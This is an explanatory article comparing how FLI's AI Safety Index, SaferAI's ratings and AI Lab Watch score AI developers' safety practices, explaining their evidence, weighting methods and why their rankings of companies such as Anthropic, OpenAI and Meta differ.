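# How three outside ratings of AI developers' safety differ in method, and why they disagree

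## What the three ratings are and what evidence they can use

An AI safety rating is a score that outsiders give an AI company for how well it guards against harm from its own models. Three projects have published such scores since 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies' risk management. Zach Stein-Perlman ran a website called AI Lab Watch until September 2025. All three cover Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). All three rank Anthropic first, but they rank the other companies differently. For example, SaferAI has Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch had it sixteen points below.

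Companies largely write their own safety rules. The main document is the safety framework, a published policy on how a company will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The idea dates from 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have since published one, under names such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they breach it. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a breach.

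A framework can satisfy a publication rule and still be vague, so it is useful to compare frameworks. Stelling and colleagues expect that if one company has already promised to hire outside auditors, its rivals will struggle to call the promise impractical. A poor public score may also embarrass a company into improving, and a detailed one shows it where to start. Regulators, investors and business customers can use the scores too. However, Stelling and colleagues concede that a company trying to avoid embarrassment may write strong promises mainly for its reputation.

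People were scoring company policies before any of the three projects existed. In late October 2023, days before the UK's AI Safety Summit, the British government published 42 recommended practices, and six companies released safety policies the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman, then had 15 researchers give each company 0, 1 or 2 points per practice. Anthropic got 82% of the available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Anthropic lost marks on auditing its data, apparently because it thought the government meant only user data and wrote nothing about auditing its training data. The mark may reflect a misread question more than a missing practice, a problem that anyone who grades companies on their documents will eventually face.

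### The three raters

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a scorecard that now comes out twice a year. The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The Index now covers nine, the five above plus France's Mistral and China's Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gather the evidence, and seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, use it to assign letter grades. Anthropic's leading score has hardly changed, from 2.64 in July 2025 to 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026, out of a maximum of 4.3. FLI is also a campaign group, and its views show in its choice of indicators, the single items on which a rater scores a company. One of the Index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists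 broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another is whether the company filled in FLI's own survey.

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Chow's *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (2024) reports that its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. A second edition followed in July 2025, which scored companies' frameworks on 65 criteria (SaferAI's word for indicators), according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to all twelve companies that had published a framework after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. SaferAI also advises some of the companies in its field. Campos's *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) says that SaferAI co-wrote the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third of the twelve with 24%. The paper by Stelling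 and colleagues discloses this connection. SaferAI still maintains its ratings, and FLI dates their latest revision to July 2026.

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Stein-Perlman. He describes himself on the site as worried that powerful future AIs will cause an existential catastrophe, and he chose his indicators with that in mind. He launched the site in 2024 and later rebuilt it from scratch. The last version covered seven companies, the same five plus Microsoft and DeepSeek. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the rebuilt site, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025 and left open whether he would return or hand it to someone else.

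FLI's Index draws on the other two ratings. For its section on safety frameworks, FLI adopted SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though FLI's own panel did the grading. For safety research, FLI built on AI Lab Watch's record of what each company had published. All three ratings put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the raters had worked independently.

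### What an outsider can see

Most of the evidence comes from the companies under review. Their safety frameworks contain promises, such as adding stronger safeguards to a model that crosses some capability threshold. A system card (or model card) accompanies a particular model and reports the tests the company ran on it, the risks the company knows of and the safeguards it added. Research papers show what a company's safety staff work on and how much of it they share. FLI also reads blog posts, interviews with executives and their testimony to governments.

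Results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, depend less on company disclosure because outside groups such as Stanford's HELM project can run the tests on released models. FLI uses four sets of benchmarks to check, for example, how well models resist misuse. It treats good results as a minimum requirement, since a model can pass every test and still do harm in use.

FLI credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. Press reports can also contradict a company's written policies. FLI's reviewers found Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and, in their view, suppressed dissent in other cases.

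Raters can also ask the companies directly. In April 2026, FLI emailed the nine companies a voluntary survey of 35 questions. Many were about whistleblowing, and others were about outside testing and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Much of the relevant evidence is still not public. FLI cannot judge how much a company spends on protecting the files that hold its trained models, because companies rarely disclose it. No public document would let an outsider score Google above a younger firm on this, even though the outsider may suspect that Google's long experience of guarding data makes it better at it. Companies disclose almost as little about how they use models internally before release. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing relates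 to internal use. It said that the testing finished only after some period of broad internal use. FLI also says that it cannot verify companies' claims one by one and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

Weak disclosure and weak practice look alike from outside. Stelling and colleagues say their scores are therefore likely to be too low for a company with careful practices but sparse documents, and too high for one with detailed promises but poor follow-through. Without independent audits, they write, outsiders cannot tell which is which. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a promised process is any good. A company may earn marks for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that the model is already dangerous by the time it reaches the threshold.

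### How a composite score works, and how two of them can differ

All three raters combine many judgments into one number per company. The usual method is a weighted average, which multiplies each indicator's score by its weight (its share of the total) and adds up the results. In an invented example, a rater scores two companies, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 100 on three indicators.

| Indicator | Weight | Alder | Birch |
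|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 60% | 80 | 40 |
| Outside testing before release | 20% | 30 | 60 |
| Safety research | 20% | 20 | 90 |
| **Composite** | | **58** | **54** |

Alder's total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 58. Birch's is 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 54. Alder ranks first by four points because of a good document. A second rater could rank Birch above Alder in three ways.

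One difference is scope, meaning which practices and documents a rating takes into account. Suppose the second rater thinks promises are too easy to make, so it drops the framework and weighs testing and research equally. Birch then leads by 75 to 25. Scope can also differ within a single indicator, when two raters look for the same practice in different documents. For example, Anthropic described in a 2022 paper how it attacked its own models to find unexpected failures. SaferAI's first edition drew on all public documents, so that paper could count. SaferAI now reads only frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues explain that a practice described in 2022 may have been a one-off experiment that the company has since dropped.

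The second is measurement, where the raters read the same passage and score it differently. Say the second rater notices that Alder's framework is full of phrases like "we may consider" and gives it 60 instead of 80. Alder's total then falls to 46, below Birch's 54. SaferAI does mark down such language, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a framework meets a given requirement. On their scale, the step from "partially addressed" to "moderately addressed" is worth 25 points. If all 65 criteria counted equally (they don't), one such disagreement would shift a company's total by about 0.4 of a point, and three would be enough to close a one-point gap like the one between Meta and Google DeepMind.

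The third is weight. If every score in the table stays the same but the weights change to 40%, 30% and 30%, Birch wins by 61 to 47. Published evidence cannot settle this dispute, because it is about how much each practice matters for safety. Stein-Perlman called his own weights and his scores on particular items "largely judgment calls".

Scope and weight overlap a little, since leaving an indicator out has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of zero. When two ratings clash, it still helps to know whether they differ in scope, weight or measurement. A reader can check a difference in measurement by going back to the document to see who read it better. But if the ratings differ in scope or weight, both raters may have read everything correctly and still rank the companies in opposite orders.

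### The scores side by side

The ratings in the table below date from different times. The AI Lab Watch figures are from 13 July 2025, almost a year before FLI stopped collecting evidence for its latest edition. Stein-Perlman made small changes after that date (Stelling and colleagues cite 20% for Google DeepMind, not 21%). SaferAI's figures come from the paper, whose assessment ended before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so they predate the July 2026 revision of SaferAI's ratings. OpenAI's letter grade comes from FLI's scorecard, but a sentence elsewhere in the same report gives it as C+.

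The percentages also measure companies against different standards. SaferAI's 100% is an ideal it derived from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, while 100% on AI Lab Watch meant doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list. Comparing the order of the companies within a column is safer than comparing the numbers across a row.

| Company | AI Safety Index (July 2026; evidence to 3 June 2026) | SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues; assessment closed before February 2026) | AI Lab Watch (13 July 2025) |
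|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 3% |

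## The AI Safety Index: letter grades from an expert panel

The letter grades in the first column of that table come from FLI's panel of outside experts. The panel includes machine-learning professors, such as Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, and governance specialists, such as Oxford's Robert Trager.

### From evidence to grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The last column below gives the share of a company's total that each indicator would account for if a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, though reviewers can choose other weights.

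| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Share per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's published framework | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability | 4.2% |
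| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers | 4.2% |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary agreements, lobbying | 1.7% |

FLI's staff prepare a grading sheet for each domain that sets out what each indicator covers, why it matters, and what FLI found about every company. One indicator in the July 2025 sheets covered whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and FLI rated how much detail each company's system card gave. On biological and chemical weapons, FLI rated Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus, which reported more than ten evaluations, "high". It rated the cards for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate". Meta said that experts had tested Llama 4 but gave no details, which FLI rated "minimal". FLI found no such tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

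The reviewers therefore begin with a summary that already contains a judgement, and the judgement is partly about reporting.

The sheets also summarise relevant laws and codes, including California's SB 53 and the rules that apply to Chinese companies. FLI offers these summaries as background, not as a marking scheme. Reviewers then give each company one letter grade per domain, from A+ to F. They grade against a fixed standard rather than on a curve, so every company could fail. Written explanations are optional, and not every reviewer grades every domain.

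Each letter grade corresponds to a number, as in American universities: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0 for an F. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

### The July 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
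|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
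| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The largest gap between companies next to each other in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic has the best or joint-best letter in every domain, though FLI puts OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment because OpenAI tested for a wider range of dangers and worked with a more varied set of outside testers. The grades don't show this difference, because both companies got the same letter in risk assessment and FLI did not publish numerical scores for the domains in this edition.

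The three leaders got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. Reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy for keeping much more capable systems under control, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The three still scored above the other six because of their published research and support for outside researchers.

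Reviewers had complaints even about the companies that earned a C+ for risk assessment. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model FLI examined. In such a trial, one group attempts a harm-related task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Almost no company had let independent experts check its safety evaluations. In the current harms domain, reviewers counted a company's real-world record against it even when its benchmark results were good, and they cited a lawsuit against OpenAI over a user's suicide.

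No company has scored above a C+ in any edition. In the first edition, every safety framework got a D+ or lower, which did not surprise specialists at the University of York. They pointed out that the frameworks relied on testing finished models, whereas safety engineers would want safety designed in from the start.

### What equal domain weights do

Giving every domain a sixth of the total is a strong claim about what matters, because it makes a company's openness count as much as its plans for preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing contributed at least 0.55 points to its total of 2.66, and its D+ for existential safety contributed at least 0.22.

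FLI published domain scores to two decimal places in the December 2025 edition, which makes it possible to test how much the weighting of domains matters. Anthropic had the highest score in all six domains, so no set of weights could have moved it from first place. OpenAI came second. Google DeepMind beat it on current harms and existential safety, but existential safety would have had to count more than ten times as much as each of the other domains for Google DeepMind to take second place.

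Further down, the order depended on how the domains were weighted. xAI came fourth with 1.17, Z.ai fifth with 1.12 and Meta sixth with 1.10. Meta had 0.85 for information sharing, while xAI had 2.20. Without that domain, Meta would have come fourth with 1.15, and xAI would have had 0.97. Halving the domain's weight would also have put Meta ahead of xAI. FLI presented Meta's rise to fourth place in July 2026 as one of that edition's main findings, but Meta would already have been fourth seven months earlier under a slightly different formula.

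Within a domain, reviewers follow no formula. In FLI's July 2025 edition, one reviewer wrote that they had stressed risk treatment and governance when grading the frameworks because "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot" if nobody at a company has the authority to act. Another reviewer could read the same sheet and care most about how precisely a company defines its danger thresholds. The shares in the table above are therefore only a guide, and nobody outside the panel can work out how many points a company would gain by, say, publishing its whistleblowing policy.

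### How 0.03 points cost OpenAI a letter

FLI gives each company the highest letter grade whose minimum its score reaches, without rounding up. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much over the same period, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is a C+, although it is much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B- than to the bottom of the C+ range.

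A change of 0.03 is tiny for a panel of this size. Suppose a domain has three graders, the minimum FLI set in December 2025. If one of them raises OpenAI from C to C+, the domain score rises by 0.1 and the total by less than 0.02, and two such changes would have restored OpenAI's overall C+.

The letter grades are reported more widely than the numerical scores, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Those grades don't show that OpenAI scored 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind and was 0.02 points short of a C+.

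FLI itself got the grade boundary wrong in its written ranking, where it gives OpenAI a C+ that doesn't match its own scale. Elsewhere in the same document, FLI refers to "eight companies" but lists nine, perhaps because the wording was left over from December, when there were eight. It also writes that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, though the best grade was a D+. These errors don't change any score, but they are a reason to quote FLI's numerical scores rather than its text.

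### Four editions, and what changed between them

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | C |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | C+ (2.64) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ (2.67) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ (2.66) |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates the first edition to November 2024 on its website, but the one-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), is dated 11 December. United Nations University reports that Anthropic received a C in that edition. The July 2026 edition was the latest listed on FLI's home page as of 2 December 2026, although the Index comes out twice a year and last winter's edition appeared in December.

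The original six companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI. FLI then added one company per edition: DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. It mostly picks companies whose models rank near the top of a public leaderboard, and since 2026 it also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur are the only reviewers who have served on all four panels. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio left after the first.

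FLI says that it keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company's practices over time. This is true of the last two editions, which share 35 indicators, but much less true of the first two. Between those, FLI cut the list from 42 indicators to 33 and changed part of the panel, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. The reviewers did credit OpenAI with real steps, such as publishing its whistleblowing policy. But the headline of FLI's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), suggests that Google DeepMind had slipped, and a change of rank across two different sets of indicators cannot establish that.

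DeepSeek is a clearer case. Its score for current harms almost doubled between July and December 2025, from 0.85 to 1.67, without the model becoming twice as safe. FLI listed the same model, R1, both times, but changed the tests. It dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, an area in which DeepSeek had done particularly badly, and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. FLI's reviewers also praised Chinese companies for following new national rules on watermarking, so part of the rise may reflect a change in conduct.

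In the same edition, FLI also made a less visible change, moving lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing. In July 2025 the panel had lowered the governance grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against AI safety laws, and had noted with approval that Anthropic and Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, supported a Californian bill. In December the governance scores of the first three companies rose by 0.84, 0.80 and 0.43 respectively, while Anthropic's fell by 0.88 and xAI's by 0.65. Moving the indicator would push all five scores in these directions even if no company had changed anything. But it probably explains only part of the shift, because some companies had made changes. Google DeepMind, for instance, had told FLI more about its whistleblowing policy.

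Some changes in score do reflect changes in conduct. Anthropic began training on users' conversations by default in August 2025, after being the only company in the Index that didn't, and FLI names this as one reason for its lower score on current harms. Individual grades can also change while the total barely does. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's total stayed nearly the same, but its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its grade for governance rose from B- to B. Its framework grade also rose, even though reviewers criticized the company for weakening its pause commitment. xAI's governance grade dropped from D to F in the first edition for which it did not answer FLI's survey, and the lack of a response may account for some of the fall.

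The totals are therefore poor evidence of change. The grading sheets are better evidence because they record specific facts about each company, so a reader can check whether a policy or test listed in one edition is missing from the next.

### Should experts choose their own weights?

FLI lets reviewers set their own weights so that they can emphasise whatever they consider most critical. There is a good argument for this, because a fixed formula keeps adding up points even when one failure makes the rest worthless. In July 2026, for example, FLI's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Meta did not match their policies. An expert can decide that a record of retaliation cancels out a well-written policy, which would still earn points under a formula. Experts can also respond to events that nobody foresaw when choosing the indicators. And without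 a fixed formula, companies will find it harder to tailor their documents to the scoring.

Relying on an expert panel makes the grades less consistent. The July 2026 edition introduced an indicator on military use. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned earlier bans on military applications, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, whose "questionable military engagements" they criticised. Anthropic still had the best grade in the domain, so the criticism probably did little damage, but it is hard to see why the indicator should count against only one company.

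Reviewers may even disagree about whether a practice is good. FLI's existential safety domain gives companies credit for letting anyone download their models, because outside researchers can then study them. In December 2025 two reviewers questioned this, saying such releases might do more harm than good. FLI accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that giving them discretion can make grades less consistent.

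Outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagree. The usual check is inter-rater agreement, meaning how often graders who work separately give the same score to the same evidence, but calculating it requires the individual grades, which FLI keeps confidential. A domain score of 2.0 might come from three Cs, or from one A, one C and one F. FLI could show how widely the grades vary by publishing their range for each domain, without naming reviewers.

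FLI also doesn't publish how many people graded each domain, and in at least one edition the number may have been as low as two. In July 2025 xAI scored 1.85 for governance. Under FLI's letter values, two graders could produce that average with a C and a C-, and four or six graders could also produce it, but three or five could not. FLI's minimum of three graders appears in its account of the next edition, so it may not have applied in July.

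The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic project, is easier to check than the AI Safety Index's letter grades. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure. Two people can score an indicator independently and count how often they agree, which they cannot do when a single letter covers nine indicators.

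For the first edition, in 2023, the team also sent companies their scores and invited rebuttals, and it still works with companies to clarify what they do. FLI surveys companies before the panel grades them and accepts corrections by email, but its published method doesn't include a chance for companies to contest their grades before publication.

Scoring item by item also makes change easier to trace. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025, a change in conduct that any reader can verify. The fall in the average score from 58 to about 40 is harder to interpret, because Wan and colleagues substantially revised their indicators in between. Their index therefore shares some of FLI's trouble with comparisons over time.

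The checklist index is clearer, but it covers a narrower question. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. These scores don't show that IBM is better prepared to control a dangerous model, because the index doesn't assess that. A checklist can only establish that a plan for controlling superhuman AI exists, and deciding whether the plan is any good takes judgement. This seems a sound reason to use experts, but not a reason to hide how far they agree.

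### Indicators that reflect FLI's own campaigns

FLI issued the superintelligence statement that it wants companies to endorse, so it is grading them partly on whether they support its own campaign. The endorsement and the survey response are two of the ten indicators for information sharing. Two more cover whether companies' leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and what public positions the companies take on AI safety laws.

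The endorsement can have only a small effect on a company's total. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, raising this one from an F to an A+ would add 0.07 points. But that is enough to change the order of companies in the middle of the table. In December 2025, Z.ai finished 0.02 points ahead of Meta, and reviewers had acknowledged that Z.ai's leaders endorsed the statement. FLI does not release the grades needed to tell whether the endorsement put Z.ai ahead.

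In FLI's defence, the indicator is public and FLI's staff don't give the grades, so a reviewer who finds it irrelevant can ignore it. Someone who believes that superintelligence could end humanity will also think that a company's willingness to wait is relevant to its safety. But a company might oppose a prohibition for respectable reasons and still take great care with its models. It would then lose marks for a disagreement about policy. Signing is also easy, and it didn't prevent Z.ai from getting an F for existential safety in the same edition.

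The people behind the index have strong views on AI safety and regulation. FLI says that it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the panel grades companies partly on their support for regulation. Krueger, another reviewer, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that FLI published with the July 2026 results. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", as Axios reported. These opinions don't make the grades wrong, and these people may hold them because they know the evidence well. But a reader who thinks that catastrophic risk from AI is remote has little reason to accept a rating that grades it as a separate domain.

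If there is a bias, it should favour companies whose leaders speak openly about extreme risks and hurt those whose leaders dismiss them. The results partly fit this. Meta came last for information sharing in December 2025, and FLI cited both its lobbying and its leaders' record of dismissing existential risk. Mistral, which reviewers considered the most dismissive company, came last overall in July 2026, but it also failed on current harms because its models did badly on standard benchmarks. Musk's xAI got an F even though he supported FLI early on, according to The American Bazaar, so there is no sign that the index favours an old donor.

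### What the Index takes from the other two ratings

For the safety frameworks domain, FLI initially used SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. In July 2025, it said that any differences between its scores and SaferAI's came from the panel's weights. By July 2026, FLI was taking only the indicators and evidence from SaferAI. Even so, if SaferAI's analysts overlook or misread a clause, the reviewers may well repeat the mistake.

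AI Lab Watch's research record matters less because it is only the starting point for one of the four existential safety indicators. FLI adds later papers and covers companies that Stein-Perlman left out.

The frameworks domain and the research indicator account for about a fifth of a company's total if reviewers weight indicators evenly. That is too little to explain why Anthropic comes first. Without the frameworks domain and the whole domain containing the research indicator, the December 2025 scores would have been 3.0 for Anthropic, 2.6 for OpenAI and 2.2 for Google DeepMind, which leaves the order unchanged. The overlap matters more when comparing ratings of the frameworks alone, because FLI's panel and SaferAI use the same indicators and much of the same evidence for those ratings.

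## SaferAI's ratings: 65 weighted criteria applied to published safety frameworks

FLI takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which adapted them from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have established methods for deciding how much risk to accept, measuring it and checking that safeguards work. In 2025 Siméon Campos and five co-authors proposed a version of these methods for advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues turned that proposal into 65 criteria and scored twelve companies' frameworks against them. Campos and two of his co-authors also worked on the ratings paper, so SaferAI rates companies against a standard its own people helped write.

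SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, had the same basis. It scored companies out of five, and a score above four counted as "strong" risk management. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for not referring explicitly to the older literature in their frameworks, and found every company far from "strong".

### What SaferAI looks for

SaferAI sorts its criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers which dangers a company tracks, whether it searches for unfamiliar ones, and whether it has worked out step by step how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it would know it was near that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they still work after release. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions,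 who can challenge them, and who audits them.

A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept. Ideally the company states it as a probability and a size of loss, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how large a risk has become, usually a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works.

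SaferAI expects companies to pair the two kinds of indicator in if-then rules. In a hypothetical rule for hacking, if a model can complete 60% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, attempts to trick it into helping with an attack must fail at least 99% of the time. The company should also use its analysis of how attacks happen to show that a 99% failure rate keeps the risk below its tolerance. If it can't reach 99%, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

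Stelling and colleagues judge that no company has published a complete pair like this. OpenAI has numbers for part of the "if" side. One of its thresholds is a model that speeds up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But no company scores above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse.

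### How a passage becomes a score

Graders give each criterion one of seven scores. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter and 10% if it only acknowledges it. Scores of 25%, 50% and 75% are for increasingly detailed treatment, 90% is for comprehensive treatment, and 100% is for exemplary treatment. The steps are smaller at the bottom because SaferAI wants to distinguish a passing mention from no mention.

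Under criterion 2.1.1.1, for example, SaferAI checks whether a company defines its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every kind of risk it covers. A described scenario is enough, and the tolerance can differ for each risk.

| Company | Score | What its framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 75% | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each risk domain, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams |
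| xAI | 50% | A limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but none for loss of control |
| OpenAI | 50% | A definition of severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | A mention of "heightened risk of severe harm", which it does not define, and no tolerance for misaligned models |

Anthropic got 25%. Meta's score is open to dispute, because a list of outcomes to prevent doesn't show how large a chance of them the company would accept. SaferAI addresses this with two further criteria. One requires companies to attach probabilities to their scenarios, and the best score on it is 10%. The other requires a tolerance stated entirely in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability, and all twelve companies score zero. SaferAI averages the three criteria, so Meta gets 28% for defining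 its tolerance. A company that described its limits perfectly in words but gave no numbers would get only a third of the marks.

A company that writes "we may consider" also scores lower than one that writes "we will". In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" after further testing. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for monitoring whether safeguards still work, but the new score, 75%, was the highest of any company on that criterion.

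The case for penalising flexible wording is that a framework should settle hard decisions before a product launch depends on them. If a company says only that it may do something, nobody can later show that it broke its word. The case against is that nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, so a company that commits to the wrong one may have to either follow a bad rule or break a promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly for a company's own learning. But California can now fine companies for breaching their frameworks, and it can hardly enforce a statement that a company "may" do something.

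### How the criteria add up

The weights are nested. Criterion 2.1.1.1 counts for a third of the score for defining a tolerance, which counts for 80% of the score for setting one. That score counts for 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which counts for a quarter of the total. Multiplied together, these weights make the criterion worth about 2.3% of a company's final score. Other criteria have very different shares.

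| Criterion | Calculation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the risks known from the literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5.0% |
| Has a clear policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.3% |
| Defines its risk tolerance at least in words | 25% × 35% × 80% × 33% | 2.3% |
| Gives priority to the most severe and probable risks | 25% × 40% × 40% × 15% | 0.6% |

The weights reflect SaferAI's own view of what matters, and some are hard to defend. A company can earn 50% more points for covering the familiar dangers well than for making a firm commitment to pause, though the commitment is much harder to make and would protect people more. Cohere, a Canadian company that finished last overall, scored highest of the twelve companies for ranking risks by likelihood and severity, but this criterion has so little weight that it barely raised Cohere's total.

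A single judgement can still matter a lot. Meta's and Google DeepMind's scores on criterion 2.1.1.1 differ by 65 points. That difference is worth 1.5 points of the total score, which is more than the gap between the two companies' totals.

SaferAI makes some exceptions to the plain average. On security, for instance, strong verification by outsiders can replace the scores for a company's own description and testing of its measures. A company can therefore earn full marks without publishing the details of its defences if it lets outsiders check them.

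### Results for the twelve companies

| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
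| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

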